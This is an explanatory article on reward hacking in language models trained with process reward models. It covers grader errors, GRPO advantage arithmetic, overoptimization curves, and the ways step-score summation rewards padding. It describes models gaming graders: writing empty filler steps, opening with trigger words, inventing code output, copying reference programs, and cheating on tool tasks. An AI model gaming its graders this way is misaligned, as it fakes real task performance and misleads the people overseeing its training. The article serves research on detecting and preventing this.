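# Reward Hacking When a Model's Reasoning Is Scored

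## Why and how reasoning is scored

Given a hard problem, most current large language models write out their working before they answer. Researchers call this working the chain of thought. Models that write it tend to solve more problems, and because people can read it, they can also score it. Since about 2022, researchers have trained models partly by scoring the chain of thought itself, much as a teacher gives marks for method. The scores come from a grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, and graders make mistakes. When a model learns to earn higher scores without reasoning any better, researchers call this reward hacking.

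A small problem is enough to show how the scoring works. A school buys 6 boxes of 12 pencils, gives 5 pencils to each of 9 pupils, and packs the rest in bags of 3. How many bags does it fill? A model might write:

1. Six boxes of 12 make 72 pencils.
2. Nine pupils with 5 pencils each take 45.
3. That leaves 72 − 45 = 27.
4. In bags of 3, 27 pencils fill 9 bags.

### Outcome and process rewards

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. The model writes a response, a grader turns the response into a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that text like the well-scored responses becomes more likely. The model under training goes by the name of policy, because mathematically it is a rule for choosing what to write next. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, give the usual formulation. The state $s_t$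 is the problem plus everything written so far, the action $a_t$ is the next token, and training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward over a response of up to $H$ tokens:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Most terms in this sum are zero. An outcome reward puts a single number at the end, which depends only on the final answer. It is 1 if the answer is nine bags and 0 otherwise. A process reward puts a number at the end of each step, based on the reasoning up to that point, so the four-step pencil solution gets four numbers.

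Suppose the model mistakenly writes 72 − 45 = 37 in step 3 and ends with 12 bags and a pencil left over. The outcome reward is 0 for the whole response, even though the first two steps are correct. A process grader could score those two steps 1 and the third 0. If the model instead argues that there are nine bags because there are nine pupils, its answer is correct and the outcome reward is 1. Only a grader that reads the argument could catch the faulty reasoning.

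A few lines of code can check a final answer when the correct answer is on file, but no program that simple can check a reasoning step written in ordinary prose. Having people read every step of every response during training would be far too slow. Researchers therefore train a second model, called a process reward model (PRM), to score each step. An outcome reward model instead gives one score to a complete solution.

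### Building a process reward model

The recipe starts from an ordinary language model and a pile of solutions, cut into steps (usually at line breaks) and labelled step by step. The PRM learns to predict each label from the problem and the text so far. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, give the standard training loss for one solution of $n$ steps, where $y_i$ is 1 if the label calls step $i$ correct and 0 if not, and $r_i$ is the probability that the PRM assigns to "correct":

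$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\,y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\right]$$

The loss is small when the PRM confidently predicts the label and large when it confidently predicts a different one. Because the loss measures only how well the predictions match the labels, the PRM learns any systematic errors in them. After training, the PRM gives any new step a score between 0 and 1. Some newer graders write out an assessment before giving a score.

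The best-known human labels come from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an OpenAI paper first released in May 2023 (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2024). Paid labelers marked steps in solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written to problems from MATH, a dataset of difficult math problems. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels across 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The labelers rated steps as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify; a positive step also makes progress. To make better use of the labelers' time, they were mostly shown solutions that the researchers' best PRM at the time rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each.

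Human marks of this kind measure whether a step looks right and sensible to a careful reader, so they miss any error the reader misses. OpenAI accepted only markers who agreed with the researchers' own marks at least 75% of the time on a 30-question screening test, which helps but leaves room for error. The marks are also a poor measure of progress. In an early phase of the project, markers chose among alternative next steps, and some solutions got stuck in endless runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made no progress. When the researchers later combined the PRM's step scores into a score for the whole solution, they counted neutral steps as positive because that worked slightly better, so a correct step that adds nothing counts as much as one that advances the solution.

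They multiplied the step scores, which gives the probability that every step is correct if the scores are taken at face value. Four steps at 0.95 come to about 0.81, and eight such steps to about 0.66, so the product slightly penalizes long solutions. The rule for combining step scores matters a good deal once a model trains on the result.

Human marking is expensive, and most later PRMs rely at least partly on automatic labels. *Math-Shepherd* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the most widely copied method, which needs no human to read the solutions. A model finishes a solution $N$ times from a given step, and each final answer is checked. The "hard" label marks the step correct if any of the $N$ continuations reaches the right answer. The "soft" label is the share that do.

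In step 3 of the earlier example, the model wrote 37 for 27. If one of eight continuations redoes the subtraction and finishes with nine bags, the false step gets a hard label of "correct" and a soft label of one eighth. The opposite error occurs on difficult problems, where all eight continuations can fail even after a correct step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that the automatic label estimates the chance of future success from a step, not the step's correctness. The label also depends on which model writes the continuations. When Shao and colleagues marked 160 steps by hand, their hard labels agreed with the marks 86% of the time with four continuations per step. More continuations made the agreement worse, probably because each extra attempt is another chance to recover from a bad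 step.

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, tested how much the source of the labels matters by training otherwise similar PRMs on three kinds of label. They evaluated the PRMs in two ways. In ProcessBench, the PRM must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none, and the score combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors. In best-of-8, the PRM picks one of eight solutions, and the experimenters check only that solution's final answer.

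| Source of step labels | Training samples | Finding errors (ProcessBench) | Right answers (best-of-8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The ranking reverses from one test to the other. A PRM trained to predict final success is decent at picking right answers but much worse at noticing bad steps. The best-of-8 differences are small, though, and none of the three PRMs beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2%. The human labels also cover different solutions from the other two sets, so only the second and third rows are directly comparable. Keeping only solutions where the labels from the judge and the continuations matched on where the error was removed about 60% of the data, and a PRM trained on the rest found errors about as well as one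 trained on all the judge's labels.

Getting good labels cheaply is still the main difficulty. *SCAN*, a 2025 paper on cleaning up automatic labels, treats noise as the chief obstacle to using them, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) still calls reliable step labels the central challenge for PRMs.

### What the first comparisons found

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. It used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One model learned from final answers alone. It saw five worked examples, wrote many solutions to each training problem, and then trained on those that ended in the right number. Another learned by imitating the human-written solutions in the dataset, which the researchers counted as a process-based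 method because the model had every step to copy.

With a majority vote over 96 attempts, the two models gave wrong final answers at nearly the same rate, 23.5% for the outcome-based model and 22.3% for the imitator. But among solutions with the right final answer, human raters found at least one bad step in 19.8% from the outcome-based model and 11.4% from the imitator. One of the outcome-based model's solutions, a calculation about face masks, reached the correct total through a step stating that "there are 2 days in a day". The raters often disagreed. The rates were 7.9% and 4.8% counting only errors that both raters saw, and 31.7% and 18.0% counting errors that either saw. The imitator's rate was lower in both cases, but the exact figures are unreliable.

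The same team trained a PRM on 9,856 human step labels and used it in reinforcement learning. Starting from the imitator, training with the PRM cut the rate of bad working to 3.8% and the rate of wrong answers to 12.9%. Training with an outcome reward model did as well, at 3.4% and 12.7%. The outcome model's scores for individual steps agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier than working out the answer internally, so the outcome model learned to check steps. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers.

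Lightman and colleagues then found a clear advantage for step labels, using harder problems and far more step labels. For each of 500 test problems from MATH, a fixed model wrote 1,860 solutions, and a reward model chose one. The PRM's choices were correct on 78.2% of problems, against 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority voting. The two reward models had trained on different data, so the researchers also ran a smaller controlled comparison in which the large PRM supplied the labels instead of humans. Training on step labels gave better results at every amount of data. The researchers attribute the apparent conflict with the DeepMind result to scale, since a few step labels work about as well as many outcome labels, and the advantage of step labels appears as their number grows.

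That experiment involved no reinforcement learning, so the PRM chose among solutions from a model that had never trained on its scores. The result is strong evidence that PRMs can rank solutions well, but it doesn't show what happens when a model learns from the ranking.

Shao and colleagues showed that a process reward model (PRM) can be useful for training even when its labels are noisy. They trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, with a reward after each reasoning step from a PRM built on automatic labels. Its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With rewards from an outcome model instead, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%.

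### Why score the steps at all

One practical reason to score reasoning is that an outcome reward doesn't show where a long solution failed, so the training algorithm must somehow decide how much to strengthen or weaken each step. This is called the credit assignment problem. It gets worse as problems get harder, because most attempts then contain an error somewhere, and marking another one wrong adds little information. Step labels show how many steps were correct before the first error. Lightman and colleagues believe this explains their PRM's strong results.

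Reasoning is also scored in the hope of making models safer. Rewarding a model for results encourages any method that earns the reward, including methods its developers would forbid. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant trained to maximize its users' total satisfaction. It might gradually steer people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, which would raise its reported ratings. If evaluators instead judged each action on its own merits, the assistant might still influence people, but training would not push it to do so, because the later change in their preferences would add nothing to the reward for the earlier action. Lightman and colleagues argue similarly that scoring the steps directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, while scoring results uses the results as a stand-in. They were also pleased to find that the safer method performed better, since developers are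 slow to adopt safety measures that reduce accuracy.

The safety argument requires each step to be judged without regard to what it later brings about, and actual training does not always meet this condition. Labels made from continuations violate it because they rate a step by its results. Adding all the step rewards into one total also weakens the argument, since an early step can then gain from high scores on later ones. The DeepMind team avoided this by treating each step as a separate episode with its own reward. Uesato and colleagues also caution that the written steps need not match the computation that produced the answer. None of these mathematics experiments really tested the hoped-for safety benefit, because arithmetic problems give a model no users to manipulate.

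### When the grader is wrong

Both reasons assume a grader that can tell good steps from bad. For the case where the reward departs from what its designers wanted, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, supplied the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected total of the true reward under policy $\pi$, and $J_2(\pi)$ the expected total of the proxy, the reward that training actually uses. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

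$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of behaviour raises it while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the reverse. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists. An incomplete reward can therefore be harmless, but it seldom is. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are considered, including those that choose actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies identically.

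*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition canonical and notes that it is strict. The definition concerns whether a harmful change exists, not whether training will find it. When training does find one, the proxy and true reward typically rise together for a while, then the true reward collapses as the proxy keeps rising. Everyday usage is looser. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, which also covers a model that raises its score by padding its reasoning with empty steps, without changing the quality of its answers.

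With a PRM, the proxy is the sum or product of predicted step labels, which differs from the true reward, sound reasoning. Lightman and colleagues print solutions in which their best PRM approved a miscounted set of choices and a botched long division, and they note its slight bias towards approving steps. Searching larger pools for high-scoring solutions did little to exploit these errors. On the easiest fifth of problems, the outcome model's choices got slightly worse as the pool grew, while the PRM's held steady. Smaller PRMs were less robust. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter reward models chose worse solutions as the number of candidates increased, while 70-billion-parameter models chose better ones.

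Training puts more optimization pressure on a PRM than search does, because the model changes in response to the scores and can produce solutions unlike any the PRM has seen. Even *Math-Shepherd*, a success, may show this problem. Before reinforcement learning, its PRM picked right answers to MATH problems more often than majority voting did, 37.3% to 35.1%. After the policy had trained on PRM scores, majority voting did better, 42.3% to 41.1%. Shao and colleagues suggest that the policy had improved beyond what the PRM could grade well. The results are equally consistent with the policy having begun to write solutions that the PRM overrates.

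Researchers now treat the second possibility as a standard risk. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on PRM scores can exploit systematic quirks in them, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that PRMs reintroduce, at the level of individual steps, the gameability that automatic answer checks had removed. Liu and colleagues conclude from the published comparisons that PRMs are often better for selecting among finished solutions, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where plain outcome rewards sometimes perform better.

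## How a grader's mistake becomes a habit

Reinforcement learning changes a model through thousands of small updates. In the methods now common for reasoning models, each update compares several of the model's responses to the same problem. If the grader scores a bad response above the others for any reason, the update makes the model more likely to produce responses like it.

### From score to update

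A standard algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning models, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure. One update has four stages:

1. The policy writes a group of responses to one problem. DeepSeek used groups of 16, with 32 problems per update.
2. The grader gives each response $i$ a score $r_i$.
3. The algorithm converts each score into an advantage $A_i$, which measures how far the response scored above or below its group.
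4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that responses with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

The advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean score and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, the typical distance of a score from the mean. In the fourth stage, the algorithm tries to increase the average of $w_i A_i$, where $w_i$ is the probability of response $i$ under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Two restraints keep the policy from changing too fast. The algorithm stops rewarding changes that push $w_i$ far from 1 in a single update, and it subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference model.

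Suppose the model makes four attempts at the pencil problem and gets it wrong every time. Three attempts are plainly written and score 0.2. The fourth is just as wrong, but it has neat headings and a confident tone, and the grader gives it 0.8. The mean score is 0.35 and the standard deviation is about 0.26, so the advantages are about −0.58 for each plain attempt and +1.73 for the stylish one. The update makes the whole stylish response more likely, including its wrong subtraction, so the model is a little more likely to write headings and sound confident next time.

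An accurate grader would have given all four attempts the same low score. Every advantage would then have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from this problem. The whole update therefore comes from the grader's mistake.

The size of the grader's mistake hardly matters, because dividing by the standard deviation puts small and large score differences on the same scale. If the stylish attempt had scored 0.21 instead of 0.8, the advantages would have been the same. Some variants of GRPO omit this division, and in those a small error has a small effect.

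If the group also contains a correct answer, the update still reinforces the style of the wrong attempt, but it reinforces the correct solution more. With scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 for the stylish wrong attempt and 1.0 for the correct one, the advantages are about −0.98, −0.98, +0.70 and +1.26. Grading errors therefore do the most damage on problems that the model can't yet solve. *Kevin* (2025), which trained models to write fast programs for graphics chips, had this problem. Its smaller models often copied the reference program they were supposed to replace. When a model failed to write any working program of its own, the copies were probably the only responses with a positive reward, so the normalization reinforced them disproportionately. The researchers switched to a more capable starting model, which still found other shortcuts.

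Each update that rewards the overrated style makes it more common, so more groups contain it and more updates reinforce it. Once every response has the style, it no longer earns a higher score than the alternatives in its group, and the updates stop reinforcing it, but nothing pushes the model back. This can happen even if the model doesn't know that a grader exists. When a process reward model (PRM) scores each step, an overrated kind of step spreads in the same way.

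### Random and systematic errors

The style became a habit because the grader overrated it every time. If the 0.8 had been a random error, the next error would have raised the score of some other response, and the effects would mostly have cancelled over many groups.

The arithmetic is simplest for a grader that only accepts or rejects. Let $\rho^+$ be the chance that it accepts a wrong response and $\rho^-$ the chance that it rejects a correct one. A correct response then earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$. The advantage depends on differences between responses, so what matters is the gap:

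$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A grader that accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of correct ones has $J = 1 - 0.1 - 0.2 = 0.7$. If the errors are random, about 70% of the average push towards correct answers remains, before the division by the standard deviation. When $J = 0$, the model learns nothing, and when $J$ is negative, it learns to give wrong answers.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic grading and found that models often tolerate a lot of random error. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which leaves $J$ at only 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of MATH problems, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed. In another set of experiments, with a fixed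 training budget and a penalty on moving away from the reference model, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points.

Systematic errors depend on some feature of the response, such as a word or a format, so the model can learn to trigger or avoid them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors of both kinds in an otherwise perfect checker and trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers. The models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when the checker had no planted errors.

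| Planted error | What the model learned | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random acceptance or rejection | No particular habit | Slower progress, usually to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in English | Answering in Chinese, or confusing the language detector | Slower progress |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Approximate answers | Stuck below the clean run |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Opening with the word, then mostly sound working | Stuck below the clean run |
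| Accepts anything containing "python" | Writing code and making up its output | Collapse to near zero |

The two trigger words had such different effects because of the behaviour that came with them. "Certainly" tends to come before ordinary working, so accurate arithmetic survived. "Python" tends to introduce a block of code, and since the models couldn't run code, they invented the result. To measure this, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

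$$C(t) = \mathbb{E}\left[A^*(y) \mid y \text{ contains } t\right]$$

Here $A^*(y)$ is the advantage a perfect grader would give response $y$, and $C(t)$ is the average of $A^*(y)$ over the responses that contain the trigger. A positive $C(t)$ means that responses with the trigger tend to be better than average. In tests of many three-token phrases, common triggers with a negative $C(t)$ led to collapse, and common triggers with a positive $C(t)$ usually left the model stuck. Rare triggers with a negative $C(t)$ tended to disappear, because correct answers without them won the comparison before the habit could spread.

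A grader's overall error rate is a poor predictor of how well the trained model will do. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, yet the models trained with it did worse. They probably learned to give answers that were consistently too high or too low.

These were planted errors on a simple task. Real graders have several flaws at once, and a model can exploit only the ones it can trigger at will. In a coding study that Gupta and Joshi cover, weak tests accepted some wrong programs and inflated the training reward, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed.

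### Why good ranking is not enough

The strongest early results for PRMs came from using them to rank a fixed model's solutions. Those solutions were ordinary responses, so the tests measured how well the PRM judged familiar kinds of text.

Suppose the PRM badly overrates a response that the model writes once in a million attempts. A best-of-8 test will almost certainly miss it. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero purely by reinforcement learning, using 10,400 updates of 512 responses each, or about 5.3 million responses. In a run that long, a one-in-a-million response would appear about five times even if it never became more likely, and each high score would make it more likely. The model can also reach the overrated response gradually, through slightly odd responses that score slightly better than normal ones.

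No training set can cover everything the policy might write. Pan and colleagues point out that a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens allows $|V|^H$ possible texts of length $H$. As the policy moves away from the examples used to train the grader, the grader has to extrapolate.

The usual way to compare graders does not test for this. It measures how often a grader prefers the better of two responses, and in most benchmarks those responses come from models other than the one being trained. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that this accuracy may be misleading, because in training the grader scores only what the current policy writes. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced one of these benchmarks, found that accuracy on it was a good guide to best-of-N selection, but that a high score was necessary and not sufficient for success in reinforcement learning. In experiments in *When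 Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on the same benchmark was negatively correlated with how much a grader improved the model it trained. These results all concern graders of general helpfulness, so they apply to PRMs only by analogy.

One study in Gupta and Joshi's review found that a PRM left unchanged during reinforcement learning became less accurate as training went on. In another, a grader without answer keys caught 68% of the wrong responses from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. The second study involved no reinforcement learning, so stronger models may make mistakes that are harder to spot even when they aren't trained against the grader.

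### The overoptimization curve

The classic measurements of how far a grader can be trusted predate today's reasoning models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to track the true quality of a model's responses while it trained on an imperfect grader. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and called its scores "gold". They labeled 100,000 comparisons between responses with this model, trained smaller proxy graders on most of those labels, and then optimized responses against the proxies.

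To measure how far optimization had moved the policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of how much likelier each response has become. A divergence of 10 means that the new policy's responses are typically about 22,000 times likelier than they were originally. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed simple formulas for best-of-N selection and for reinforcement learning (RL):

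$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ take different values in the two formulas, but in both, $\alpha$ governs the early improvement and $\beta$ how strongly the damage builds up. The proxy score keeps climbing while the gold score rises, peaks and then falls. Setting the derivative of the RL formula to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold score is $\beta d^*$. At about 2.7 times $d^*$, the model is back to its original quality. Larger proxy graders had a smaller $\beta$, so the peak came later and was higher. The best-of-N formula, fitted on selections from up to 1,000 responses, correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

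Selection can therefore exploit a grader too, but only slowly. Choosing the best of $N$ responses gives a KL divergence of at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, about 1.2 for 8 responses and only about 10 for 60,000. Each reinforcement learning update builds on the last, so training can move the model much further. However, KL divergence isn't a fair way to compare the two methods. When Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores, the curves looked similar, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. So a small amount of training against a flawed grader can help more than selection, but continuing past the peak is dangerous.

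The paper also shows why random error alone can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed around zero. Among responses with proxy score $\hat{x}$, the average true score is

$$\hat{x}\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise in a grader's scores varies as much as true quality does, half of any apparent improvement is real, and more optimization never makes the responses worse. Gao and colleagues still find a fall in true quality, which they attribute mainly to responses unlike those in the grader's training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout that data, the grader learns to score longer answers higher and continues to do so after the extra length has stopped helping.

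Their calculations suggest that replacing the grader during training should help. If researchers divide the distance $d$ into $k$ equal stretches and train a new grader after each one, and the constants stay the same, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$. The part of the loss that comes from noise remains.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not study PRMs or written reasoning, and its gold standard was itself a model. But its curve has held up in at least one quite different setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same RL formula fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate grader. It is less clear how the curve depends on the amount of grader training data. Gao and colleagues varied that amount but found no explicit law for it, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*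 (2026) notes.

### DeepSeek's account of PRMs

DeepSeek cited this work when it explained why it had given up on PRMs. For reasoning problems, it trained R1-Zero only on rule-based rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. In a short passage on unsuccessful attempts, DeepSeek gives three reasons against PRMs. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labeling doesn't scale. Third, a PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes extra computing power and complicates training. DeepSeek found PRMs good for reranking responses and guiding search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

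People have relied on this passage more than its evidence justifies. It gives no accuracy figures, training curves or description of the PRM. The paper's only example of reward hacking involves a general helpfulness grader, whose rewards kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. DeepSeek responded by using preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates. The company also says its failures don't show that PRMs can't produce good reasoning models. It still scored the reasoning when training the final R1, rewarding the model for keeping its chain of thought in one language and using a safety grader that assessed the reasoning along with the answer.

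Several later experiments ended the way DeepSeek warned. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a conventional PRM trained on labels led to reward hacking in every model the researchers tried. Checking the final answers on 10% of the training data did not prevent it. In another case from Gupta and Joshi's review, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a PRM's score as its reward dropped from 71.1% to 31.2% on grade-school math problems.

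Other results show that hacking is not inevitable. The *Math-Shepherd* experiments had already improved a small model with step rewards in 2023. The experiments that found hacking with the labelled PRM also tested a PRM built without step labels, which successfully trained models specialized in mathematics. A general-purpose Qwen model still hacked this second PRM, though less severely, by writing a single correct step and stopping. On data-analysis tasks, *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) got better results with process rewards than with outcome rewards alone, reaching 78.7% on one benchmark and 64.8% on another. With outcome rewards alone, the model's responses became less varied and its reward stopped rising after about 200 updates, while process rewards kept the responses more varied and the reward continued to rise.

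The duration of the process reward seems to matter a great deal. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a model to edit videos with software tools, adding a process reward to the outcome reward. With a fixed weight on the process reward, the outcome reward began to fall after update 30. The model kept gathering evidence but often failed to deliver a result, and 44.1% of its attempts were cut off, compared with 0.3% with outcome rewards alone. When the researchers instead reduced the process weight to zero between updates 20 and 30, the model averaged 0.568 on three types of task, about the same as the 0.559 with outcome rewards alone. On a fourth type, it improved on the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050 with outcome rewards alone. This is what we would expect from Gao and colleagues' curve, since training against the grader helps early on but does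 harm if it continues for too long.

DeepSeek's rule-based alternative also has problems. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave models tasks with tools and opportunities to cheat. R1-Zero cheated in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but learned mostly from example responses. The two models' training differed entirely after the base stage, so the comparison can't show that rule-based rewards caused the gap. R1-Zero's result does show that a model trained entirely without learned graders can still be prone to reward hacking.

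## How adding up step scores rewards padding or empty answers

A process reward model (PRM) can score most steps sensibly and still teach a model to pad its solutions, or to stop solving problems at all, because of how training combines the scores. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes total reward, so it adds up the step scores. If every step gets a small positive score, a model can raise its total by writing more steps. Other ways of combining the scores remove that incentive, but some of them make an empty reply the safest response.

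### Padding for points

Jiaxuan Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of this problem in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. (This is not the Gao who measured overoptimization.) They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on math problems with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO that trains a second network to predict the reward instead of comparing responses within a group. A correct final answer earned 5 points, and each step added its PRM score, between 0 and 1. The PRM was trained on automatic "hard" labels like those of *Math-Shepherd*, with eight continuations per step.

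Before training, the model solved 24.90% of the MATH test problems. Training on the success reward alone raised this to 30.58%. Adding the PRM's step scores to that reward reduced accuracy to 11.16% after one pass through the training problems, and later passes reduced it further. Adding an outcome reward model's score instead made almost no difference (30.57%), presumably because the success reward already checked whether the answer was correct.

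One problem asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The trained model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Solve", which name a task without doing it, and the PRM scored them between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps were only a single word or an emoji. "Step ready" scored 0.12 and "Step nothing" 0.13. The step scores added up to 146.42, and since no step can score above 1, the response must have had more than 140 steps.

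The high scores for empty plans are grading errors, and the labels probably explain them. A step is labeled correct if at least one of eight continuations succeeds, which is still likely after an empty step because the problem is as solvable as before. The scores at the end of the response are harder to fault, since "Step ready" deserves a low score and gets 0.12. But that score is above zero, so 42 such steps add up to more than the reward for a right answer.

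Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues confirmed this without any training. They took a solution to a word problem about sharing 220 baseball cards and padded it by hand, once with lines like "Step done." and once by repeating a step from the middle. Both padded versions had far higher summed PRM scores than the original, and the gap widened with more padding.

### Four ways to combine the scores

Let $p_k$ be the PRM's score for step $k$ of a $K$-step response, and let $c$ be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With a right answer worth 5 points, the total reward in the failed experiment was

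$$R_{\text{sum}} = 5c + \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k$$

This total has no upper limit, because $K$ has none (apart from the maximum length of a response). Jiaxuan Gao's team proposed two repairs. The first, called Clip, chooses a threshold $\eta$ and gives each step

$$r_k = \min(p_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

A step that scores above the threshold earns nothing, and a step that scores below it loses points, so adding steps cannot raise the total.

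Their other repair, Delta, subtracts from each step's score the score of the step after it:

$$r_k = \begin{cases} p_k - p_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ p_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

The last step gets no process reward because the check on the final answer already covers it. When the process rewards are added together, the $-p_2$ from step 1 cancels the $+p_2$ from step 2, and so on, until only $p_1$ is left. The total reward is $5c + p_1$, which can't exceed 6 however long the response is.

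A year later, *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proposed replacing the sum with the lowest step score, which makes the total $5c + \min(p_1, \dots, p_K)$ on the same scale.

Suppose a model writes two responses to a problem. One reaches the right answer in four steps, each scored 0.9. The other reaches a wrong answer after 100 filler steps, each scored 0.5.

| Rule | Four good steps, right answer | 100 filler steps, wrong answer |
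|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.6 + 5 = 8.6 | 50 |
| Clip, with a threshold of 0.7 | 0 + 5 = 5 | −20 |
| Delta | 0.9 + 5 = 5.9 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | 0.9 + 5 = 5.9 | 0.5 |

The PRM ranks the steps correctly in this example, since every filler step scores below every good one. But summing the step scores gives the wrong response almost six times the reward of the correct one. The other three rules score the correct response higher.

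Clip and Delta also prevented the failure in training, but the PRM still added little to the success reward. On the same small model, accuracy on MATH was 30.58% with the success reward alone, 30.30% with Clip, 30.68% with Delta and 31.44% with both. Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on six models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. When each model always wrote its most likely next token, adding the repaired step scores to the success reward gained at most 0.9 points on MATH, and one model lost 0.4. When the models sampled their answers at random, all six gained between 0.4 and 1.8 points.

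Simpler fixes failed. Subtracting a fixed amount from every step's score stops padding only if that amount is larger than the filler's score, and in the tests with hand-padded solutions, some padded versions still scored higher than the originals. (Clip also subtracts a fixed amount, but it leaves no step with a positive score.) Dividing the total by the number of steps lets a model raise its average by repeating a sentence that scores well. The padded baseball-card solution overtook the original once its closing sentence was repeated enough times. In *ScalePRM* (2025), averaging also taught models to split simple operations into many sub-steps. Standardizing the PRM's scores, as an earlier DeepSeek project had done, only delayed the problem. Accuracy was 29.66% after two passes through the data and 12.36% after five.

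### The bicycle that rode in circles

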